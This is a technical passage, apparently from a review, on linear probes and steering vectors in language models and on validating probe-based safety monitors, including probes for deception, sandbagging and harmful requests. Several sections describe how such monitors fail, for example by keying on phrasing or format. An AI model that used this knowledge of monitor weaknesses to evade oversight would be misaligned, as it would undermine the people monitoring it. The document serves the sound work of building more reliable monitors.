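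The last column of the table gives the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a share of the difference-of-means effect. Where an entry is a range, it covers directions that could not be distinguished from the best one using the data.

| Concept | Model | Best $\lambda$ for probing | Best $\lambda$ for steering | Steering effect at $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 |
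| Truthfulness | Qwen | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment | Llama | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 1.00 |

In every row, the best steering directions lie closer to the difference of means than the best probes do. In a sweep over ten layers per model, the same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the difference of means did not steer at all.

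The size of a good probe's disadvantage in steering is less consistent. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompts for both probing and steering, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The direction at $\tau$ then had only 22 to 54 per cent of the effect of the difference of means.

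A good steering vector can be a poor probe. Gemma's difference-of-means direction had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness, compared with 0.97 for the best probe, but steering with it changed Gemma's answers almost as much as steering with Qwen's difference-of-means direction changed Qwen's. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction would work in a monitor.

### Filters and patterns

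Sadeghi and Becker explain the result using a distinction from a 2014 brain imaging paper by Haufe and colleagues. A filter is the set of weights that best separates two classes, while a pattern is how the classes differ. The two can point in different directions because a filter also uses dimensions that contain no signal from the concept if they help cancel noise.

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions. The first is the sum of the concept (0 or 1), an effect of the text's topic with a variance of 1, and independent noise with a variance of 0.16. The second contains only the topic effect. The pattern, which is the difference of means, is (1, 0). The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second dimension from the first removes the topic effect. If the topic effect and the noise are Gaussian, the filter has an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.74 for the pattern.

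In this example, $w_\lambda$ is proportional to $(1 + \lambda,\ -1)$, so it turns from the filter towards the pattern as $\lambda$ grows. Multiplying the filter by the within-class covariance gives the pattern again, apart from its length:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.16 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.16\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the filter to a hidden state raises the first dimension and lowers the second, so it also changes the topic. If the model's behaviour responds only to movement along the pattern, a push along the filter has 71 per cent of the effect of an equally long push along the pattern.

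That condition is an assumption about the model. If later layers also subtract the second dimension from the first, a push of the same size changes their result by 1.41 along the filter and by 1 along the pattern, so the filter is the better steering vector. We can't determine which case applies from the covariance of the hidden states, because it describes how they vary across the texts, not how the model uses them.

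Sadeghi and Becker tested the assumption by predicting the steering effect $S$ of each direction from its angle to the difference of means, written $\Delta\mu$:

$$\frac{S(w_\lambda)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\,\cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu)$$

The two directions have the same side effect at strengths $a_\lambda$ and $a_{\Delta\mu}$. Near the probe end, the cosine was at most 0.46, and the limit on side effects meant those directions could be applied only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly, which was not enough to make up for the low cosine. In all six combinations of model and concept, the formula correctly predicted the point along the family where steering works best. It underestimated several effects, especially for sentiment and in Gemma, so movement away from the difference of means sometimes steers too.

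The distinction also matters when someone moves a direction from one model to another. Suppose a linear map $M_{A \to B}$ turns the hidden states of model $A$ into approximate hidden states of model $B$, and $M_{B \to A}$ does the reverse. A push $\delta$ and a probe $w$ then need different conversions:

$$\delta_B = M_{A \to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B \to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

The first formula carries a change in the hidden state from one model to the other. The second keeps the probe's score the same, since $w_A^\top h_A \approx w_A^\top M_{B \to A} h_B$ plus a constant. When Sadeghi and Becker converted Gemma's difference of means with the first formula, as a push, it had 62 to 81 per cent of the steering effect of the receiving model's own vector, but it had almost no effect when they converted it with the second, as a probe.

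### The last token against pooling

All the directions above come from the last token of a text. In a separate test of detection, Sadeghi and Becker compared this choice with two kinds of pooling. For max pooling, they kept the direction fitted at the last token, scored every token with it and took the highest score. For mean pooling, they averaged the hidden states and fitted a new direction on the averages. They pooled over the tokens of the answer for truthfulness and over the whole review for sentiment.

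| Concept | Model | AUROC, last token | Change with the maximum | Change with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

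The maximum did worse in all six cases, and each loss remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. With the mean, only the losses for truthfulness in Llama and Gemma remained significant. The small gains for sentiment may be due to chance, although they fit the idea that averaging works well when evidence is spread over a whole text.

Sadeghi and Becker point out that they never fitted a direction on all token positions, so their result shows only that a last-token direction transfers poorly to other tokens. A direction fitted for max pooling might do better, since Kramár and colleagues found that, in probes for long prompts, hard maxima caused far fewer false alarms when the probe was also trained with them.

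### Which tokens steering vectors come from

The table above covers only detection, so it can't show which tokens give the best steering vector. Agarwal's complaint that steering papers rarely compare pooling rules applies here, and the common methods use different rules. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) splits the choice into which texts supply the hidden states and which of their tokens to read or average.

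Contrastive activation addition uses the hidden state at a single token in each prompt, the answer letter. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as sycophancy. They took most of the questions from existing Anthropic datasets and generated the rest with GPT-4. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. The steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states at the two letters. During generation, they add this vector at every token after the user's prompt.

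The hidden state at an answer letter also represents the letter itself. Panickssery and colleagues found that these hidden states always formed separate clusters for "A" and "B", while clusters for the behaviour appeared only from about a third of the way through the layers. If "A" shows the behaviour in half of the questions, the difference between the letters cancels out in the average. If "A" shows it more often, some of that difference remains in the steering vector.

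Finding the right token can also be difficult in practice. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that reading a fixed position often captured padding or an end-of-sequence token. The paper fixed this by locating the closing parenthesis after the chosen answer separately for each model.

Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy, using full replies from the model. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes how the data are built. For each trait, the model answers 20 questions under five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it, with ten replies for each combination of question and instruction. A second model then removes replies that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. The trait can appear anywhere in a reply, which is a reason to average over the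 reply's tokens instead of reading a single one.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* provides direct evidence for averaging. Each prompt contains worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. The steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states of parallel texts in the two languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 61.0 per cent of maths problems in 12 languages correctly without steering, 65.9 per cent with mean-pooled vectors and 59.9 per cent with last-token vectors. Mean pooling did better in 11 languages and tied in Japanese.

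Last-token vectors did worse than random vectors, which reached 62.4 per cent. Random vectors can help because the researchers chose the layer, strength and position for each language on validation data, which gives any vector several chances to work. About 1.4 points of the gain from mean pooling may therefore have nothing to do with language. Averaging also suits language unusually well, since nearly every word of a text shows which language it is in.

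### Fitting at one position and adding at others

Contrastive activation addition fits its vector at one token position and adds it at many. In the notation used earlier, the two classes differ by $d_j$ at position $j$, and a last-token vector is $d_n$. Adding $d_n$ everywhere pushes the activation at position $j$ along $d_n$, even if the classes differ along another direction there. A mean-pooled vector averages the $d_j$ and may not match any of them.

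The mismatch doesn't prevent steering. Panickssery and colleagues could raise or lower all seven behaviours they tested in Llama 2's free-text answers, as rated by GPT-4, with their single-token vectors. Bajwa and Poesio left last-token directions out of their steering tests because steering changes every token, but Panickssery and colleagues' result suggests they were worth trying.

The mismatch between where a direction is fitted and where it is added also doesn't seem to explain why different directions work best for probing and steering. In the sentiment test with identical texts, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction at the same token where they added it, and steering still worked better with directions closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, they fitted at the end of the answer and steered from the end of the prompt onwards, so the positions still differed.

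Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested the two positions separately. They used descriptions of situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with these labels assigned to the options A, B and C. A vector read just before the answer steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards the intended label. The researchers then reassigned the letters without changing the vector. Under all five new assignments, the models on average moved more towards the label's old letter than its new one.

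The result depended on where they read the vector. When they read it at the end of the situation, before the options appeared, its effect on the old letters fell from 0.218 to 0.004, measured as a change in the difference between two answer probabilities. Neither rescaling the vector nor adding it at the position where they had read it restored the effect. The position used for fitting therefore caused the preference for letters. The test doesn't show that the earlier position gives a good steering vector for the concept, because a vector with no effect on anything would also pass.

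In the same experiment, Gao and colleagues computed the model's own filter, the direction along which a small push most increases the preference for one letter over another. At equal length, it shifted this preference about twice as much as the contrastive vector did (0.417 against 0.215). The best steering vector for an output is thus the direction the model uses to produce it, which a probe fitted on labelled texts may not find.

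The vectors do not always follow the letters. They followed the meaning of the labels on a dataset of moral judgements, and Qwen2.5-7B's vectors also did so on a dataset of logical relations between sentences. Multiple-choice scores can also understate a vector's effect on free text. When Gao and colleagues tested the published Llama 2 vectors, the sycophancy vector raised sycophancy in free text but not in multiple-choice answers. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and no clear effect on free text.

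In the multilingual experiments, where the vector was added affected accuracy less than how it was fitted. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* compared four places to add mean-pooled vectors. Accuracy was 64.8 per cent with the vector added to the worked examples, 63.9 on the question, 63.7 on the whole prompt and 63.2 on the single token after the examples. That range of 1.6 points is smaller than the 6-point difference between mean-pooled and last-token vectors. The worked examples are the part of the prompt most like the texts used for fitting, but the differences between places are too small to show that this resemblance helped.

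Heyman and Vandeputte likewise found little difference between adding a vector to the reply alone and adding it to the question and the reply. They found a larger difference when the strength could vary from token to token. They had compared the hidden states of the same reply with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, and the instruction changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all. Ordinary steering gives every token the same push, so they replaced it with

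$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w^\top h + b)\,z$$

The vector $w$ is a probe whose output sets how much to steer each token, and $z$ is the steering vector. Training adjusts both to imitate the effect of the instruction. The method uses separate vectors for reading activations and changing them, much as attention pooling uses separate vectors for finding a token and scoring it.

They scored how strongly the replies showed three persona traits, from 0 to 100, and compared the methods at the same level of coherence. With one steered layer, variable strengths scored higher than a constant vector trained in the same way: 91 versus 79 on Llama-3.2-3B, 99 versus 89 on Llama-3.1-8B and 83 versus 72 on Qwen2.5-7B. With all layers steered, the two methods scored within a point of each other. Even with one steered layer, later layers partly corrected the uneven fit. The constant vector made the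 hidden states in its own layer less like those of an instructed model than they were without steering, but more like them a few layers later.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, adding a constant vector to one existing token, or to several, can reproduce the effect of extra prompt tokens on attention at a given step. The match may fail as the model generates more text and its hidden states change, and steering more positions can add conditions that must hold for the match to last.

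## How to validate a readout

A probe can have an AUROC near 1 on one dataset and rank texts backwards on another, so one good result is weak evidence that a readout is valid. The further tests a readout needs depend on what its designer wants to claim.

### Writing down the claim

| Claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking | Deceptive replies usually score above honest ones | AUROC on new texts, including new formats |
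| An alarm | The monitor catches 80 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts | Both rates at a threshold fixed in advance, on texts like those in use |
| A statement about the model | The model represents harmfulness along this direction | Controls for wording and format, and interventions on the hidden states |

A readout can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for unsafe requests on four models, using the mean over the last eight tokens. The training prompts came from XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. On a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes ranked toxic prompts above harmless ones more often than not (AUROC 0.67 to 0.84). But a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent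 of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

Validating a readout as an alarm also requires testing it on many harmless texts. If the true false positive rate is 1 per cent, 10,000 harmless texts produce about 100 false alarms, give or take 20. With 300 texts, there is a 5 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms.

Held-out tests, control tasks, text-only baselines and grouped folds are established practice in probing research. Multiverse analysis comes from psychology and is new to interpretability. Two other checks, crossing every fitting rule with every scoring rule and comparing which texts two readouts flag, lack the track record of the established methods. The case for them is inferred from failures such as the reversed sandbagging probes.

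### Choosing before testing

Before seeing any results, a designer should list as candidate readouts every combination of layer, token mask, pooling rule, estimator and scoring rule that they can defend. They should then choose one using validation data, freeze that choice and test it once on held-out data.

The order matters because the best of many results is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 readouts contain no information about a concept and are validated on 100 examples of each class. Their AUROCs vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the results are independent, the highest is 0.58 on average. A fair estimate therefore requires data that were not used to choose the readout.

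The frozen choice should include the threshold and the training run, since either can change which misuse probe performs best. Held-out models are a further test, because a token position that works in one model family may fail in another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses held-out data from a base model to choose a layer for each probe and token position, then applies those choices unchanged to a different model.

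Choosing a separate layer for each token position allows every readout to be tested at its best layer, but it mixes the effect of the tokens with that of the layer. When comparing 19 pooling rules in *PoolBench*, Agarwal used one layer per model and chose it with plain mean pooling, so that the choice would not favour a more elaborate rule. Scores for the 323 combinations of concept and pooling rule had rank correlations of at least 0.96 between layers. However, some concepts are much harder to detect than others, so the correlations would be high even if the ranking of the pooling rules changed between layers.

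Agarwal also calculated beforehand that the benchmark could detect a difference of about 0.05 in AUROC for a single concept. Without such a calculation, nobody can tell whether two readouts with similar scores perform equally well or the test is too small to separate them. Averaged over all concepts and models, the best pooling rule beat the last token by only 0.016, while changing the estimator changed AUROC by 0.15. On concepts of medium difficulty, however, the best rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

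### Crossing fitting with scoring

A comparison between a last-token probe and a mean-pooled probe usually changes the direction and the score together. Testing all four combinations separates the two effects. The AUROCs in this table are invented:

| Direction fitted on | Score read from | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Last token | Mean | 0.78 | 0.62 |
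| Mean | Last token | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mean | Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The usual comparison would give 0.80 for the last token and 0.60 for the mean in both cases. In case A, the mean-pooled direction does badly under either scoring rule, so the designer should fit a different direction. In case B, both directions work at the last token but neither works on the mean, so the designer has to change the scoring rule, because a new direction would not help. The frozen sandbagging test measured only the first and last rows.

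The mixed combinations need some care with scaling, because many probes divide each dimension by its standard deviation in the training data, and single tokens vary more than averages do. One solution is to divide each weight by that standard deviation instead, as Tsatsos does to compare probes. The resulting direction ranks texts in the same order and works on raw hidden states, so it can score any set of tokens, though each combination still needs its own threshold.

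### Reporting the whole grid

Psychologists introduced multiverse analysis in 2016 to deal with a similar problem. Raw data usually need processing, and several ways of doing it may be equally reasonable. A multiverse analysis runs the same test on each resulting version of the data.

The original demonstration re-examined a published claim that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships. In the first study, only 7 of 120 reasonable ways to classify and exclude participants gave a statistically significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 ways did, and the result depended heavily on whether women dating one partner counted as single.

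Specification-curve analysis is a closely related method. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) run a set of analyses that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant, and plot all the results in a graph. The graph usually orders the results and marks the choices behind each one underneath.

Redundant pooling rules are easy to overlook. In Agarwal's benchmark, a software bug made one of the 19 rules identical to the mean on every passage, so a tally of successful rules would include the mean twice.

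*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied multiverse analysis to circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. The study covered one language task and one model, GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 planned combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about the model. For 41 per cent of these circuits, the statement was that the behaviour occurs in early layers, the most common result. The next most common, at 28 per cent, was that it occurs in late layers.

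Mahale measures such disagreement with the flip rate, which is the chance that a random pair of analyses does not produce the same statement:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of analyses that lead to statement $c$, and $N$ is the total number of analyses. The flip rate was 0.73, and fixing the most influential setting, the measure used to evaluate circuits, reduced it only to 0.59.

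The same formula applies to readouts. If 15 of 20 readouts rank deceptive replies higher and 5 rank them lower, the flip rate is 0.39. This number depends on which readouts are included, so it is not the probability that a finding is wrong. *IPMAN* (2026) describes a dispute over whether a multiverse analysis should be used to judge the spread of results or to find the choices that matter. For a monitor, finding the choices that matter is more helpful because it shows what the designer has to get right.

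Direct applications to probes are hard to find. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) comes close in a neighbouring field, reanalysing a study based on automatic text classification under 960 combinations of choices. Agarwal's benchmark and the 2,000 deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues are also large grids, but neither crosses fitting rules with scoring rules.

### Why cosine can mislead

Researchers often compare two concept directions by their cosine. But a monitor uses scores, and those also depend on how much the hidden states vary along each axis. For directions $w$ and $v$ and hidden states with covariance $\Sigma$, the correlation between the scores is

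$$\rho = \frac{w^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{(w^\top \Sigma w)(v^\top \Sigma v)}}$$

Suppose two uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 100 and 1. The directions (0.3, 0.954) and (0.3, −0.954) have a cosine of −0.82, so they are largely opposed. Yet their scores have a correlation of +0.82, because both scores depend mostly on the first dimension, which has much more variance. Conversely, the directions (0.1, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0.995) have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores are almost uncorrelated.

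Two readouts can have scores that are correlated within each class and still rank the classes in opposite orders. For example, if the 100 and 1 are variances within each class, and the class means differ by (0, 2), the first pair of directions has AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.33. A comparison of directions should therefore include the AUROC of each as well as the correlation.

In Tsatsos's experiments, further training rotated the difference of means between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of a probe fitted before that training changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest. The rotation was not specific to safety, because directions fitted to unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts. These angles were measured on rescaled hidden states. On raw hidden states, a few very large dimensions dominated, and the cosines for one model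 family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the subset of data.

Sampling noise also lowers the cosine between two directions. One way to measure its effect is to split the data in half, fit the same rule to each half and compare the resulting directions. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did this for 1,036 concepts to check that neighbouring concepts were further apart than noise alone would make them. Each half had 500 stories on each side of a concept.

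The fairest comparison of pooling rules takes the last-token direction from one half of the data and the mean-pooled direction from the other. If the cosine between them is 0.60, and directions fitted with the same rule on each half have a cosine of 0.62, the pooling rule has made little detectable difference. If the same-rule cosine is 0.95 while the cosine between rules is still 0.60, the rules find different directions. Fitting both rules to the same half would make their directions look more alike because they would share the same sampling noise.

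### Comparing the flagged cases

Equal accuracy does not mean that two monitors agree. If each catches 900 of 1,000 attacks, they may miss the same 100 or two entirely different hundreds:

| Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | −0.11 |
| 810 | 990 | 0 |
| 850 | 950 | 0.44 |
| 900 | 900 | 1 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the monitors agree and $p_e$ is the share expected if they were independent, then

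$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two unrelated monitors with these catch rates would have 810 caught attacks in common, so an overlap that large doesn't show that the monitors are related. The missed attacks make the lack of a relationship clearer, since the two monitors would have only 10 of them in common.

The comparison should use the same false positive rate for both readouts, because lowering a threshold could increase the overlap just by flagging more texts. The overlap between their false positives should also be measured. If two monitors each flag 1 per cent of harmless texts, flagging every text that either one flags gives a false positive rate between 1 per cent, if their false positives are identical, and 2 per cent, if they share none.

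Disagreement between monitors can be useful. McKenzie and colleagues found that many combinations of a high-stakes probe and a language-model classifier did better than either alone, which suggests that the two catch different cases.

Results also need a breakdown by length and format. Suppose 95 per cent of harmless prompts are short and have a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, while the rest are long and have a rate of 10.5 per cent. The overall rate is 1 per cent, even though the monitor is unusable for long prompts.

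An overall figure can even reverse the result of a comparison. Mahale found that, across all circuit sizes, statements from discovered circuits disagreed more often than those from random circuits, with flip rates of 0.73 and 0.68. Among circuits of the same size, statements from discovered circuits disagreed less often, with a flip rate of 0.27 compared with 0.42 for random circuits.

### Controls for labels and wording

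A probe with enough parameters can memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by adding a control task that a probe can learn only by memorising. The real task was to identify a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared.

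A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real task and 71.2 per cent accurate on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one label. So the best control depends on which shortcut the designer suspects.

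When a readout depends on which tokens are chosen, a probe may detect their position rather than the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this with two controls. The first gives all hidden states at one position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so they detected more than position. The same design could test for length or format.

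Shuffling all the labels is a weaker test. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) found that accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, as it should. Shuffling helps detect leaks between training and test data, but it doesn't rule out a format shortcut, because it also breaks the link between format and label.

Random directions are a similarly limited control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs close to 0.5 for them in six models. The average would be near 0.5 regardless, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either direction. Only the narrow spread around 0.5 is informative.

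A text-only baseline tests whether the words alone are enough to predict the label. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes separated harmful from harmless requests with more than 98 per cent accuracy when the training and test data came from the same sources. A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly accepted only 8 to 37 per cent of these requests. When the phrasing was changed too, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes had learned the phrasing of typical harmful requests. However, these accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so a probe might still score the bomb request as more harmful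 than the bread request.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts a probe's score on a scale between a floor, which is what simple features of the text can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A 2023 study trained probes on true and false statements about numbers and tested them on translations. The floor was 0.49 and the probes' accuracy was 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, $U$ is 0.94, so word patterns explain almost none of the result. For probes that predict a user's age or education from a conversation, the floor was 0.92 to 0.98, about as high as the probes' own accuracy, so such data cannot show whether the model represents these attributes.

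This baseline is probably most important for mean pooling, since an average over tokens can retain a lot of information about which words a text contains. Researchers should therefore judge each pooling rule by how much it outperforms the same text-only classifier, on both old and new data. Tsatsos's probes outperformed the classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest but by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench.

### Matched data and untrained models

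Matched pairs control for topic, but both members of a pair must be in the training data or both in the test data. XSTest, for instance, pairs a question about how to kill a Python process with one about how to kill a person. Splitting near-copies that share a label makes the test too easy. Splitting a pair with opposite labels can make it too hard, because a probe that has learned the topic from one member may misclassify the other.

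Tsatsos keeps each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterparts. This grouping may have little effect. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), keeping all the continuations of a question together changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

Probing an untrained model is a stricter check on the data. The model's weights are random, so it can't have learned what harm is, but different words still produce different hidden states. If the probe works anyway, the dataset contains a shortcut.

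Researchers ran this test in 2026 on Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout training. They computed difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, with ordinary instructions as the harmless class. The directions already had an AUROC of around 0.9 or higher near initialisation, before the model had learned anything useful.

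Rewriting the test prompts with different vocabulary lowered the early AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. It stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy, so clues other than vocabulary remained. The untrained model's AUROC was closest to chance on Wang and colleagues' data, in which harmful and harmless requests share the same structure. Paraphrasing the harmless versions raised it again, because the two classes then differed in phrasing.

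Given this finding, a high AUROC on the original data can't show that the trained model represents harm, although it may do so. A designer can run the same check on any model by randomising its weights, refitting every readout and discarding test sets on which the randomised model does well.

### Causal tests and their limits

To show that a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the hidden states and observe what the model does. A monitor that only raises alarms doesn't need this test, because a direction can reliably predict a behaviour without causing it.

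*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which internal components drive a probe's score and which drive the model's output, and shows that detection and use can depend on very different components. Removing components that mattered only for the probe made its score collapse but hardly changed the output. Removing components that mattered only for the output changed the generated text every time, with little effect on the score.

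A test can also intervene on the hidden states without showing anything about behaviour. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed concept directions from 29 models and found that the separation between classes fell by 66 per cent on average, but this doesn't show that the models' answers depended on those directions. The typical reduction was about 2,550 times as large as with a random direction, though the paper points out that this ratio mostly reflects the size of the hidden state. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has an expected squared overlap of $1/d$ with any fixed direction, so doubling $d$ doubles the ratio.

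A direction that detects a concept well can still steer the model poorly, so a failed steering test does not rule out a probe as a detector.

### Cost, and the case for testing only one readout

Most of the extra readouts take little extra compute because they reuse the same hidden states. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, storing one layer's hidden states for 1,000 texts of 500 tokens takes about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Once the states are saved, a new scoring rule for a linear probe needs only a multiplication and a sum. A single million-token prompt would take up 8 gigabytes, so for long prompts, saving the token scores for each direction is better. Collecting labelled texts that match the monitor's real use takes more work, but it is necessary even for a single readout.

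For the most part, a deployed monitor used as an alarm needs only one readout that works. If a frozen monitor meets its target on a large, realistic test, the failure of another pooling rule is no reason to reject it. If most readouts in a multiverse analysis performed poorly, that would reflect the choice of readouts more than the quality of the monitor.

The objection is weaker when the traffic or the model will change, because a monitor may do well on the current test by relying on a format that later texts lack. Comparing it with other readouts can reveal this dependence before it causes failures. A developer with little time could run two or three of them on the same hidden states and read the texts on which they disagree with the chosen monitor. If most of these are long prompts, or replies in one format, the next batch of labelled data should consist of similar texts.
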